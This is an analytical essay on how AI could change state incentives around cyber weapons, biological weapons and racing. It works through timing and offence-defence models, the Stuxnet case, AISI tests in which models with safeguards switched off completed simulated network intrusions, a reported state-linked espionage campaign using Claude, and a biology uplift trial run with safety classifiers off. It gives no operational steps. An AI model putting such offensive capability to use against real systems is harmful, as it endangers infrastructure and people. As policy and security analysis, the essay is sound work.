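Even if State A cannot escape nuclear retaliation, it may have uses for a cyber weapon against State B's power grid or telephone network. Such a weapon can lose its value much faster than a missile because it usually relies on a flaw in the target's software and stops working once the flaw is fixed. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's makers and users do not yet know about and so have had no days to fix.

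State A can lose a zero-day without using it, because State B may find the flaw in a routine check or replace the software for unrelated reasons. Using the weapon makes the loss more likely. A may therefore lose the weapon unused if it waits, but if it attacks over a minor dispute, it may have no weapon left for a major one.

### A model of timing

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this choice into a calculation. The stakes, s, are what A would gain by using the weapon this year. A knows the current stakes, but only how likely each level is in later years. Stealth, S, is the chance that the weapon will still work next year if A uses it now, and persistence, P, is the same chance if A leaves it alone. The discount factor, w, reflects a preference for gains now over later ones, so when w is 0.9, a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

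Let V be the weapon's expected value, counting everything A can hope to gain from it over the years. If A attacks now, it gains s and may still have a working weapon next year, which is worth wSV today. If it waits, it has only the prospect of a working weapon next year, worth wPV. Attacking is at least as good as waiting when

s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the weapon, which equals the extra risk of losing it multiplied by what it would be worth next year.

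V depends in turn on how selective A is. Suppose A attacks whenever the stakes reach some threshold. If q is the chance that they reach it in a given year, and G is A's average gain when they do, then

V = qG ÷ (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

A can work out V for each possible threshold and choose the threshold that makes V largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die, so the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Suppose w is 0.9, P is 0.9 and S is 0.5. If A attacks at stakes of 3 or more, q is two-thirds and G is 4.5, so qG is 3. The denominator is 0.43, and V is about 6.98. A threshold of 2 gives 6.80 and a threshold of 4 gives 6.76, so 3 is best. The rule gives the same answer, because 0.9 × 0.4 × 6.98 is about 2.5, which is between 2 and 3.

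| Type of weapon | P | S | V | w(P − S)V | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps well, often survives use | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.98 | 2.51 | Stakes of 3 or more |
| Keeps well, rarely survives use | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.55 | 3.27 | Stakes of 4 or more |
| Keeps badly, often survives use | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.36 | 0.57 | At once, whatever the stakes |

Stealth and persistence both make a weapon more valuable, but they have opposite effects on timing. High persistence is a reason to wait, since an unused weapon will probably still work in a more serious crisis, while high stealth is a reason to attack now, since the weapon will probably still work after it is used.

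A war may matter far more than any number of ordinary disputes, and a die understates the importance of such rare events. Axelrod and Iliev therefore change the possible stakes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. For the weapon with P of 0.9 and S of 0.5, the best threshold is then 16, so A would attack at only the top two of the six levels instead of the top four. They warn that a state should not judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees in quiet times, because an enemy may be saving its best weapons.

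The model also leaves out the victim's response, which Axelrod and Iliev suggest for later work. A user of the model has to subtract the expected harm of retaliation from the stakes, s, and the risk of a nuclear response could make s negative in almost every year.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that spread from machine to machine, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 enrichment centrifuges. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

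According to Axelrod and Iliev, Stuxnet probably had low persistence, because it used four zero-days and a repair to any of them could have crippled it. It also had good stealth, since its designers concealed it carefully enough to escape detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth much more before Iran could build a weapon than afterwards. All three factors favoured using the worm early, which is apparently what the attackers did.

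The claim about persistence is open to doubt. If each of the four flaws independently had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting would be about 66 per cent. But Axelrod and Iliev also cite a study of two web browsers in which other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the known flaws over three years. At that rate, the chance of all four lasting a year would be at least 93 per cent.

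Using the worm early still makes sense on those figures if it was likely to survive being used. If S was 0.8, for example, then with P at 0.93 the threshold in the die example is 2. Stuxnet illustrates the model well, but it is a weak test because the stakes were so high that almost any plausible values of P and S would have favoured an attack.

Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by about six months. The worm also spread beyond Natanz, which its makers seem not to have expected, and the attack became public. Axelrod and Iliev point out that this broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by cyberattack and alerted infrastructure operators in many countries, including the United States, to their weaknesses. Shortly afterwards Iran launched cyberattacks, one of which spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Mistakes in the program used in that attack suggested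 that Iran had prepared it in haste. A government that counts only the damage to its target will therefore overestimate the stakes and attack too readily.

### How AI changes the calculation

A state that keeps a zero-day in reserve risks someone else finding the flaw. AI raises that risk, because models that can find software flaws let every rival and defender search much more. Axelrod and Iliev considered a similar change in 2014, when a growing market was encouraging more people to look for zero-days. They concluded that more searching would reduce persistence, and that owners would use their weapons sooner and over smaller stakes. In the die example, cutting P from 0.9 to 0.6 while S stays at 0.5 lowers the threshold from 3 to 1.

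Stealth may fall too. If B's own AI can spot an intrusion within hours and help engineers repair the flaw, A will seldom be able to use the same weapon twice. Lower stealth gives A a reason to wait, but it only partly offsets the effect of lower persistence. With S at 0.1, the threshold is 2 when P is 0.6, compared with 4 when P is 0.9.

Losing a weapon matters less if A can soon replace it. Axelrod and Iliev's equations do not include replacement, but it is easy to add. Let r be the chance that A's AI finds a substitute for a lost weapon by the following year. The gap between P and S, which is the extra risk of losing the weapon by attacking, shrinks by a factor of 1 − r. For a weapon with P of 0.9 and S of 0.1, the threshold falls from 4 to 3 if r is 0.5, and to 2 if r is 0.9.

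A therefore has more reason to use its cyber weapons often, both because they expire sooner and because they are easier to replace. The case is strongest for espionage and minor sabotage, where A risks losing little more than one flaw among many. A large attack could also reveal how good A's AI is at finding flaws, and B might respond by disconnecting or rebuilding its systems. A could not make up for that loss with a quick search for new flaws. Flaws in specialised equipment, such as the controls of a particular power station, will also be harder to replace than flaws in software that runs on millions of computers.

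A temporary lead adds a deadline. Suppose A can use its weapon only once, the weapon is certain to work for six months, and B will then be able to block it. The stakes each month are again equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. A can find its best policy by working backwards from the last month. In the sixth month, it should attack at any stakes, because the weapon is about to become worthless. Having the weapon at the start of that month is therefore worth 3.5, the average of the possible stakes. In the fifth month, A should attack only at stakes of 4 or more, because waiting is worth 3.5. By the same reasoning, it should wait for stakes of at least 5 in the fourth, third and second months, and for 6 in the first.

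A government following this policy would look restrained for most of its lead and be most dangerous at the end. B could easily misread the early restraint as proof of good intentions. But if retaliation for any attack would reduce A's payoff by 5, A would gain from attacking only when the stakes are 6, even in the last month.

Real leads have no fixed end date, but we have some evidence on how long they last. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in mid-2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures measure how fast ability spreads and don't show how fast particular flaws disappear.

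### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Scholars often express it as a ratio of costs. If a state must spend $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful.

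Their model of cyberattacks works in a similar way. Suppose B's systems contain N flaws, of which an attacker finds a and the defenders find d. Neither side's search affects the other's, and the defenders repair whatever they find. The number of zero-days left for the attacker is, on average,

a(N − d) ÷ N

Suppose there are 100 flaws in total (N = 100). If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defenders missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, it has none. Better tools on both sides help the attacker at first, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws. Once each side finds more than half, better tools help the defenders, because the defenders miss few of the flaws the attacker finds.

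Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated searches for software flaws would have an uncertain short-term effect on the balance between attackers and defenders. If both sides use similar tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. In the long run, they expect defenders to benefit decisively if tools can find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. That condition may be hard to meet. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study that counted more than 400 serious problems in the Firefox browser and more than 800 in Chrome over three years, while new versions kept adding others.

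Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, which can take time. Another study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found that about 30 per cent of publicly disclosed flaws still had no patch a month later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that defenders invest. Leading technology companies probably will, but many other organisations lag behind. This gap matters a great deal in a conflict between states, because essential services often run on old equipment. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes a 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that energy companies still depend on systems that were not designed to be connected to the internet. AI could favour defence at B's software companies years before it does at its power stations.

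Writers on the subject usually assume that states are worse off when attack becomes easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), for example, links a stronger defence to a weaker incentive to attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* disputes the assumption, using a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, a strong defensive advantage is best for both states, but a moderate offensive advantage is worse than a large one, because under a moderate one states must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack is very easy, wars are more likely but shorter and less destructive. This probably does not apply to a cyberattack on a nuclear power, since a quick success in cyberspace could start a much longer war by other means.

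### AI cyber capability in 2025 and 2026

AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute cyber tasks with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months among leading models. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

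The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models succeeded at nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure their limits. AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task. This kept results comparable over time but understated what the models could do.

Longer simulations are a better test of whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In May, a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

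AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports on a much harder test. The simulated company had stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

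If a model can find a new route into a hardened network for a few hundred dollars, an attacker has less reason to save the route it already has. But AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off and no human defenders trying to stop them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. The network was small, and its layout was unlike that of most modern companies. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Disabling a country's power supply would also take more than a complete success against an office network.

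In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Like AISI's tests, the rating is about what a model could do, and is not evidence that any state has used it as a weapon.

Evidence suggests that actual attacks are more ordinary. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. A year later the NCSC described several incidents since September in which attackers used autonomous hacking tools to break into organisations and disrupt their work. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers exploited old weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, not new flaws. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that some attackers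 used cheap open models.

The timing model helps to explain this pattern. An attack through a weak password is easy to repeat against the next careless victim, so a state has no reason to save it for a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev gave a similar explanation for China's routine espionage, which continued for years after its discovery because many targets did not keep their defences up to date. A state would have much more reason to hold back an attack that exploits a rare flaw in a rival's power grid. The attacks that defenders see in peacetime are therefore a poor guide to what AI has added to the most dangerous arsenals.

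### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies can try to give defenders an advantage by releasing their strongest models to them before attackers get anything similar. OpenAI, for example, limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding software flaws may help attackers as well as defenders, so it matters who gets them first.

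Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows what a head start can achieve. Suppose again that B's systems contain 100 flaws, and that a new model allows its users to find 50 of them instead of 10. If only the defenders have the model, the attacker is left with an average of 5 zero-days. Once the attacker has it too, the average rises to 25 if the defenders have found no more flaws, but stays at 5 if they have found 90 by then. The benefit lasts only if defenders use the head start to find and repair most of the remaining flaws.

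Operators may have little time to replace old industrial equipment. AISI expects that access to restricted capabilities may spread, and open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones. The NCSC now advises organisations to identify and fix flaws within hours, not days, and to take systems offline if they cannot maintain them. A bank can follow that advice much more easily than a power station that cannot shut down for every repair.

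Early access also creates a conflict between a government's aims. A and B use much of the same software. If A's companies repair a flaw in it, they protect A's grid, but once the repair is public, it also protects B's grid and disables any weapon that relied on the flaw. A's intelligence agency would have a reason to keep some discoveries secret, or to use its existing weapons before the repairs reached B. A could report flaws in shared software and keep secret only those in equipment that B alone uses. That would make A safer and let it keep some weapons, but B could not check which flaws A had kept secret.

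## AI-enabled biological weapons and why a state would want them

A biological weapon uses a disease-causing organism, or a poison that an organism produces, to sicken or kill. The attacker may lose control of it after release, and State A cannot protect its own people from an infectious disease as easily as it can repair a software flaw in its own power grid before exploiting the same flaw in State B's. States have seldom used biological weapons in modern war, though several have spent heavily on building them. Whether AI would change this depends on why states have held back, and Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, finds no agreed explanation.

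### Poor weapons for a battle

Most military objections to biological weapons are practical. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004) lists delayed effects, dependence on the weather, the risk of infecting one's own troops and long-lasting contamination. An army that has to take a bridge tomorrow gains nothing from making the defenders ill next week, and it may not want to send its troops through a contaminated area.

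Koblentz, a political scientist, nevertheless argues that biological weapons have military uses, contrary to the common view. Delay matters much less when the target is a supply base far behind the front, or the enemy's economy. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all drew up plans for such attacks.

He also argues that biological warfare strongly favours the attacker. When he was writing, a new vaccine cost $300–400 million and took eight to ten years to develop, while a state needed only two or three years to turn a pathogen into a weapon. American intelligence estimated that Iraq's entire programme cost $100–200 million. The Pentagon spent more than $250 million on vaccinating its forces against a single disease, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of its 2.4 million service members had completed the course. Koblentz admits that these comparisons are crude. The attacker's advantage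 depends heavily on surprise, since a defender that knows which disease to expect can stockpile treatments and immunise the people most at risk.

### Why states built them anyway

Fear that a rival is developing biological weapons can be enough to make a state start its own programme. During the Second World War the Allies greatly overestimated German work on biological weapons, which Hitler had forbidden, and responded with crash programmes of their own, both defensive and offensive. Meanwhile, the American military badly underestimated Japan's programme.

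States may also want biological weapons because they can be used secretly. An outbreak may look natural at first, and it may contain no evidence of who caused it. Japan and South Africa both used biological agents for sabotage and against insurgents. Koblentz expects such weapons to appeal mainly to states that want to overturn the existing order by force, because the weapons are illegal, work best by surprise, and leave intact the cities and factories that an expansionist state may want to seize. But he also says that almost every nuclear power has developed biological weapons at some point, so a state does not have to be weak or desperate to want them.

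Some governments also hoped that biological weapons would deter attack. The political scientist Susan Martin argued that they could allow even small states to deter great powers, much as nuclear weapons do. Koblentz replies that deterrence requires an assured ability to retaliate. A state that has just suffered a surprise attack cannot wait for the right weather to use a biological weapon, and it cannot be sure what the weapon would do, because nobody can test one realistically without experimenting on people. The state must also tell the enemy about the weapon for the threat to work, which helps the enemy prepare, whereas revealing nuclear missiles does not make them any less destructive.

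Two of Koblentz's cases show how secrecy defeats deterrence. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a hidden reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, and the commanders in charge of them had authority to fire if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. The United States and Israel did not learn of this policy until 1995, so it cannot have influenced them during the war. In the late 1960s, North Korea reportedly acted aggressively because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would restrain the United States, which knew nothing about them and reacted forcefully.

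State A would therefore find it hard to turn a lead in biological weapons into bargaining power. State B could also threaten nuclear retaliation without building a biological weapon of its own. For both reasons, the first-mover advantage is smaller than the number of people such a weapon could kill might suggest.

### The American renunciation and the Soviet programme

The United States decided it could do without biological weapons, and President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that it would renounce them. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme had just come to fruition after 25 years of effort. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970. Over the next three years the government destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research.

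Officials said publicly that the weapons were unpredictable and of little military use. Koblentz adds that they had concluded that biological weapons were destructive and fairly easy to acquire, which made their spread a serious threat to the United States. The country's nuclear and conventional forces could already cause enormous destruction and deter a biological attack, so it gave up little by setting an example.

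Britain, which had also ended its programme, then proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Earlier negotiations had always combined them with chemical weapons. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that Moscow opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of these weapons. It allows research, as well as work for protective or other peaceful purposes, but does not define what counts as protective. It has no provisions for verifying that members comply.

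When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it was starting a massive expansion of its own offensive programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken. It began in the 1920s and continued under the Russian Federation into at least the 1990s.

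American intelligence missed much of this. Nixon had assured the public that his agencies would watch other countries' programmes carefully, but according to a 1970 government report, they had no useful information on Soviet production or stockpiles. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an important Soviet research institute, defected to Britain. His information led British and American intelligence to double their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities.

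Moscow may simply have seen an opportunity, since its main rival was disarming and nobody would inspect Soviet laboratories. Its earlier conduct fits this explanation. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union treated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons, as a promise not to use them first, and kept developing them.

Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, suggest that American intelligence encouraged this doubt by spreading false stories about continued secret production. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that they think Soviet officials increased production of at least one weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. The false stories cannot explain why the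 programme began, because it had started decades earlier, and the evidence that they drove its wider expansion is tentative. But if Leitenberg and Zilinskas are right, American intelligence was undermining the president's announcement.

The case suggests that other states may not copy one state's restraint. The American renunciation helped to produce a treaty but did not stop the Soviet Union from building biological weapons. The number of states suspected of having a programme rose from four in 1972 to thirteen by 2002, although it might have risen further if the United States had kept its own. The United States does not seem to have suffered much from disarming alone, because it could still threaten nuclear retaliation. State A could safely follow its example if it had other ways to deter B, but it would run a much greater risk if the weapon it gave up was its only protection.

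The people who run a weapons programme may not follow their leader's decision. In 1975 congressional investigators found that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins despite Nixon's order to destroy them. In May 1990 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, secretly ordered an end to weapons research at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. Its head, General Yury Kalinin, inserted a loophole that protected its funding, then withheld the decree from the directors of its institutes. A foreign government that judged Gorbachev's intentions correctly would have been wrong to infer from them that the weapons research had ended.

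### Defence that looks like preparation for attack

A government that is keeping its promise not to develop biological weapons can look as if it is breaking it. Scientists who develop vaccines have to study the diseases an enemy might use, and they need much the same equipment and skills as scientists who develop weapons. *Living Weapons* (Koblentz, 2009) calls this overlap between military, medical and defensive work a "multiuse dilemma", which limits verification and makes threats harder to assess.

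In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon and the CIA had secretly built a small production plant and tested weapons of Soviet design. The agencies said the work was defensive and legal. But they had not told the National Security Council about some of it, and the United States had left some of it out of its annual declarations to the United Nations. That year the United States also rejected a draft agreement on verification, saying it would miss secret weapons work and expose commercial and military secrets.

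AI could make this security dilemma worse by speeding up defensive research. Suppose State A used AI to prepare treatments for diseases that do not yet exist. State B would want to know how A had chosen which diseases to prepare for, and A could not easily show that it had no plans to create them.

### What would make first use pay

A biological attack is worthwhile for State A only if A expects to gain more than it loses from retaliation and from the disease spreading to its own side. Suppose A would gain 10 from attacking B. There is a 40 per cent chance that the disease reaches A's own people, for a loss of 100, and a 20 per cent chance that B identifies A and retaliates, for a loss of 1,000. A's expected losses are 40 from the disease and 200 from retaliation, far more than the gain.

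Solving only one of these problems would not be enough. If A could protect its people completely, it would still expect to lose 200 from retaliation, and it would gain overall only if B had less than a 1 per cent chance of identifying it. If A could attack with no chance of discovery, it would still expect to lose 40 to the disease. The numbers are invented, but the losses from a nuclear power's retaliation will be very large on any reasonable estimate.

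A weapon that harmed some populations and spared others would give A selective protection. Fearon accepts that AGI might help design one, but his educated guess is that human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems would make it hard to use successfully. He still regards such weapons as a risk. He cites a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler, which found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen, selective or not.

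A could instead vaccinate its own people before attacking. If AI made vaccines much faster to develop, that would reduce one of the main technical obstacles, but A would still have to immunise most of its population without alerting B. In December 2002, as war with Iraq approached, the United States began a smallpox vaccination campaign. By late 2003 it had reached more than 500,000 military personnel, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had planned to vaccinate. That campaign was public, and a secret one would be harder. Faster vaccine development would also help B once it had identified the disease.

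Better control would require A to predict where a disease would spread and to keep it there. Koblentz wrote two decades ago that advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons safer to handle and more effective in combat, so hopes of better control are older than today's AI models. The claim that AI will provide better control is speculative. Fearon's objection to AI forecasts of a nuclear first strike seems to apply here too, because without real test data A could not tell a good forecast from a misleading one.

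Deniability depends less on new technology. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times, and the authorities learned of the releases only years later, when the cult's leaders went on trial. The case is weak evidence that a successful attack would stay anonymous, because the cult had used harmless strains by mistake and an attack that makes nobody ill is easy to miss.

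AI might make a biological attack easier for A to deny if it allowed many more groups to make biological weapons, because B would then have more suspects. AI could equally help investigators trace an outbreak to its source. A also has to consider that B might retaliate on suspicion alone, especially during a war.

### Evidence on AI help in the laboratory

AI companies and governments treat biological misuse as one of the most important emerging risks to study, partly because AI models do well on written tests of biological knowledge, sometimes better than experts. A model that answers questions well may still offer only limited help to someone working in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) consider this gap understudied and cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 among other works on it.

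Their own trial is the largest public experiment on the question. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block dangerous requests, were off. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks relevant to biological misuse, with no human guidance and no training beyond safety and the use of AI.

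Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily account for the difference, but with so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

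The trial is weak evidence about states. State A can hire experienced scientists, give them years to work and buy whatever equipment they need. AI might help these scientists less than novices because they already know the basics, or more because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The trial also did not test whether AI could solve the problems of protection, control or deniability that make these weapons unattractive to states. The models used in the trial are more than a year old, and AI has improved considerably since.

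Lack of ability has probably not been the main obstacle to biological weapons for most states. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the United States Congress, estimated that more than 100 states could develop them. In 2002 only thirteen were suspected of doing so. If the other states held back because they saw little use for such weapons, AI that only makes them easier to build would not change many governments' minds.

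### Small groups and a possible common interest

Many individuals and small groups lack the ability that states already have. Fearon is slightly more worried about them, and about laboratory accidents, than about states. A government has a population to keep healthy and can expect retaliation. Fear of retaliation may help to explain why the main powers held back poison gas in the Second World War. Fearon reasons that if AI allowed anyone to create and release a deadly infectious disease, at least one of the world's eight billion people would try.

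Fearon suggests that small groups have struggled to produce and deliver biological weapons on a large scale, and that trying to do so makes them easier to detect. These difficulties would matter less if AI helped them create a disease that spread by itself. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, expects AI to lower the barriers to biological weapons dramatically by 2027. Hong and colleagues found no dramatic effect on novices in mid-2025, but their results cannot rule out such an effect with later models.

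Koblentz gave more weight to states, whose programmes were more numerous and more advanced than those of terrorists. The two dangers are connected, because a state programme can supply a small group with people or materials. According to NTI, analysts worried after the Soviet Union collapsed that other countries' programmes would recruit its former weapons scientists. When South Africa closed its programme in 1993, it failed to account properly for the documents and materials. A state that builds biological weapons to guard against a rival may therefore arm someone it cannot deter.

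Both A and B would then have reason to limit the spread of AI tools for making biological weapons, even while competing in other areas. Fearon compares this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to see a common interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks the United States and China might reach a similar understanding about biological and chemical weapons. Another reason to limit the spread is the risk of a catalytic war, which a third party secretly starts between two states. The third party could, for example, attack A and make it look like B's work. Strategists feared such wars in the 1960s as nuclear weapons spread, and Koblentz thinks biological weapons could cause them.

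Acting on this common interest would be much harder than it was with nuclear weapons, because biological research brings enormous medical and economic benefits and prohibited work is difficult to detect. Volpe places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verifiable agreements between states. A and B could still agree to keep the most dangerous biological abilities out of AI models that anyone can download, which would not require inspectors in either country's laboratories. But A's restrictions would achieve little if B's companies published equally capable models without them, so each state would depend on the other to comply.

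## Racing: the models and the case for and against

Racing means speeding up development, with less safety or caution, because a rival may finish first. A government is racing when it cuts short the tests on a new model because its spies report that another state is three months behind. Building data centres quickly because AI is profitable does not count as racing.

Political scientists usually define an arms race as two or more rivals building up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in 2021 that military competition in AI did not fit this definition. He still thought the competition dangerous, because governments that believe they are in an arms race may field AI systems before testing them properly.

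In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States and China are yet racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on advanced chip sales to China, and China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to win. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and describes the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

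Public behaviour is weak evidence of what a government does in secret, and some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a road map to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials may not distinguish a company's plans from the state's any more carefully than Chinese analysts did with AlphaGo. Rendall and colleagues accept that China may feel compelled to race if the United States keeps insisting that a race is under way.

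### A race against a rival who was not running

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear that Germany would build one first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so the fear was reasonable. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany never made a comparable effort. In November 1944, Allied intelligence officers captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg and learned from them how little the Germans had achieved.

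The project went on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left soon afterwards because the German threat had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then it had other reasons to finish. It was still at war with Japan, it had spent nearly $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. A state that starts an AI programme because of a rival may also find new reasons to continue if the rival turns out to be far behind.

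The project's scientists also had to consider the risk of a shared catastrophe, in which hurried development harms every state, including the winner. They asked whether the first test might set off a reaction that destroyed the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the physicist Arthur Compton's view that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity. Governments do not always rank defeat as the lesser loss, and much of the theory of racing is about the consequences.

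### How much safety a lead can buy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each team has a capability, which is how fast it could progress without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

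The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards each other. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. If e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team does not care who wins safely.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's best level of safety is then

s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. To draw level, the team in second place would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and a win would then be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to cut further. If enmity rose to 1, the leader could afford a safety level of only 0.2, because its rival would take greater risks to avoid losing.

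To find the average risk, the model treats every capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, as equally likely. With n teams, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e(n + 1))

as long as μ is less than e. (If μ is larger, some leaders can afford complete safety, and the formula needs an extra term.) With μ at 0.6 and e at 1, two teams face an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams it is 90 per cent, because the best two are likely to be closer together.

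More information can make disaster more likely. Suppose neither of two teams knows any capabilities, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cut also makes a win less safe, which matters half the time because each team has an even chance of winning. The two effects balance when s is μ ÷ 2e, or 0.3 in this example, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. When the teams know their capabilities, safety depends on the gap between them, and teams that are almost level take almost no precautions. The gap averages only 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent.

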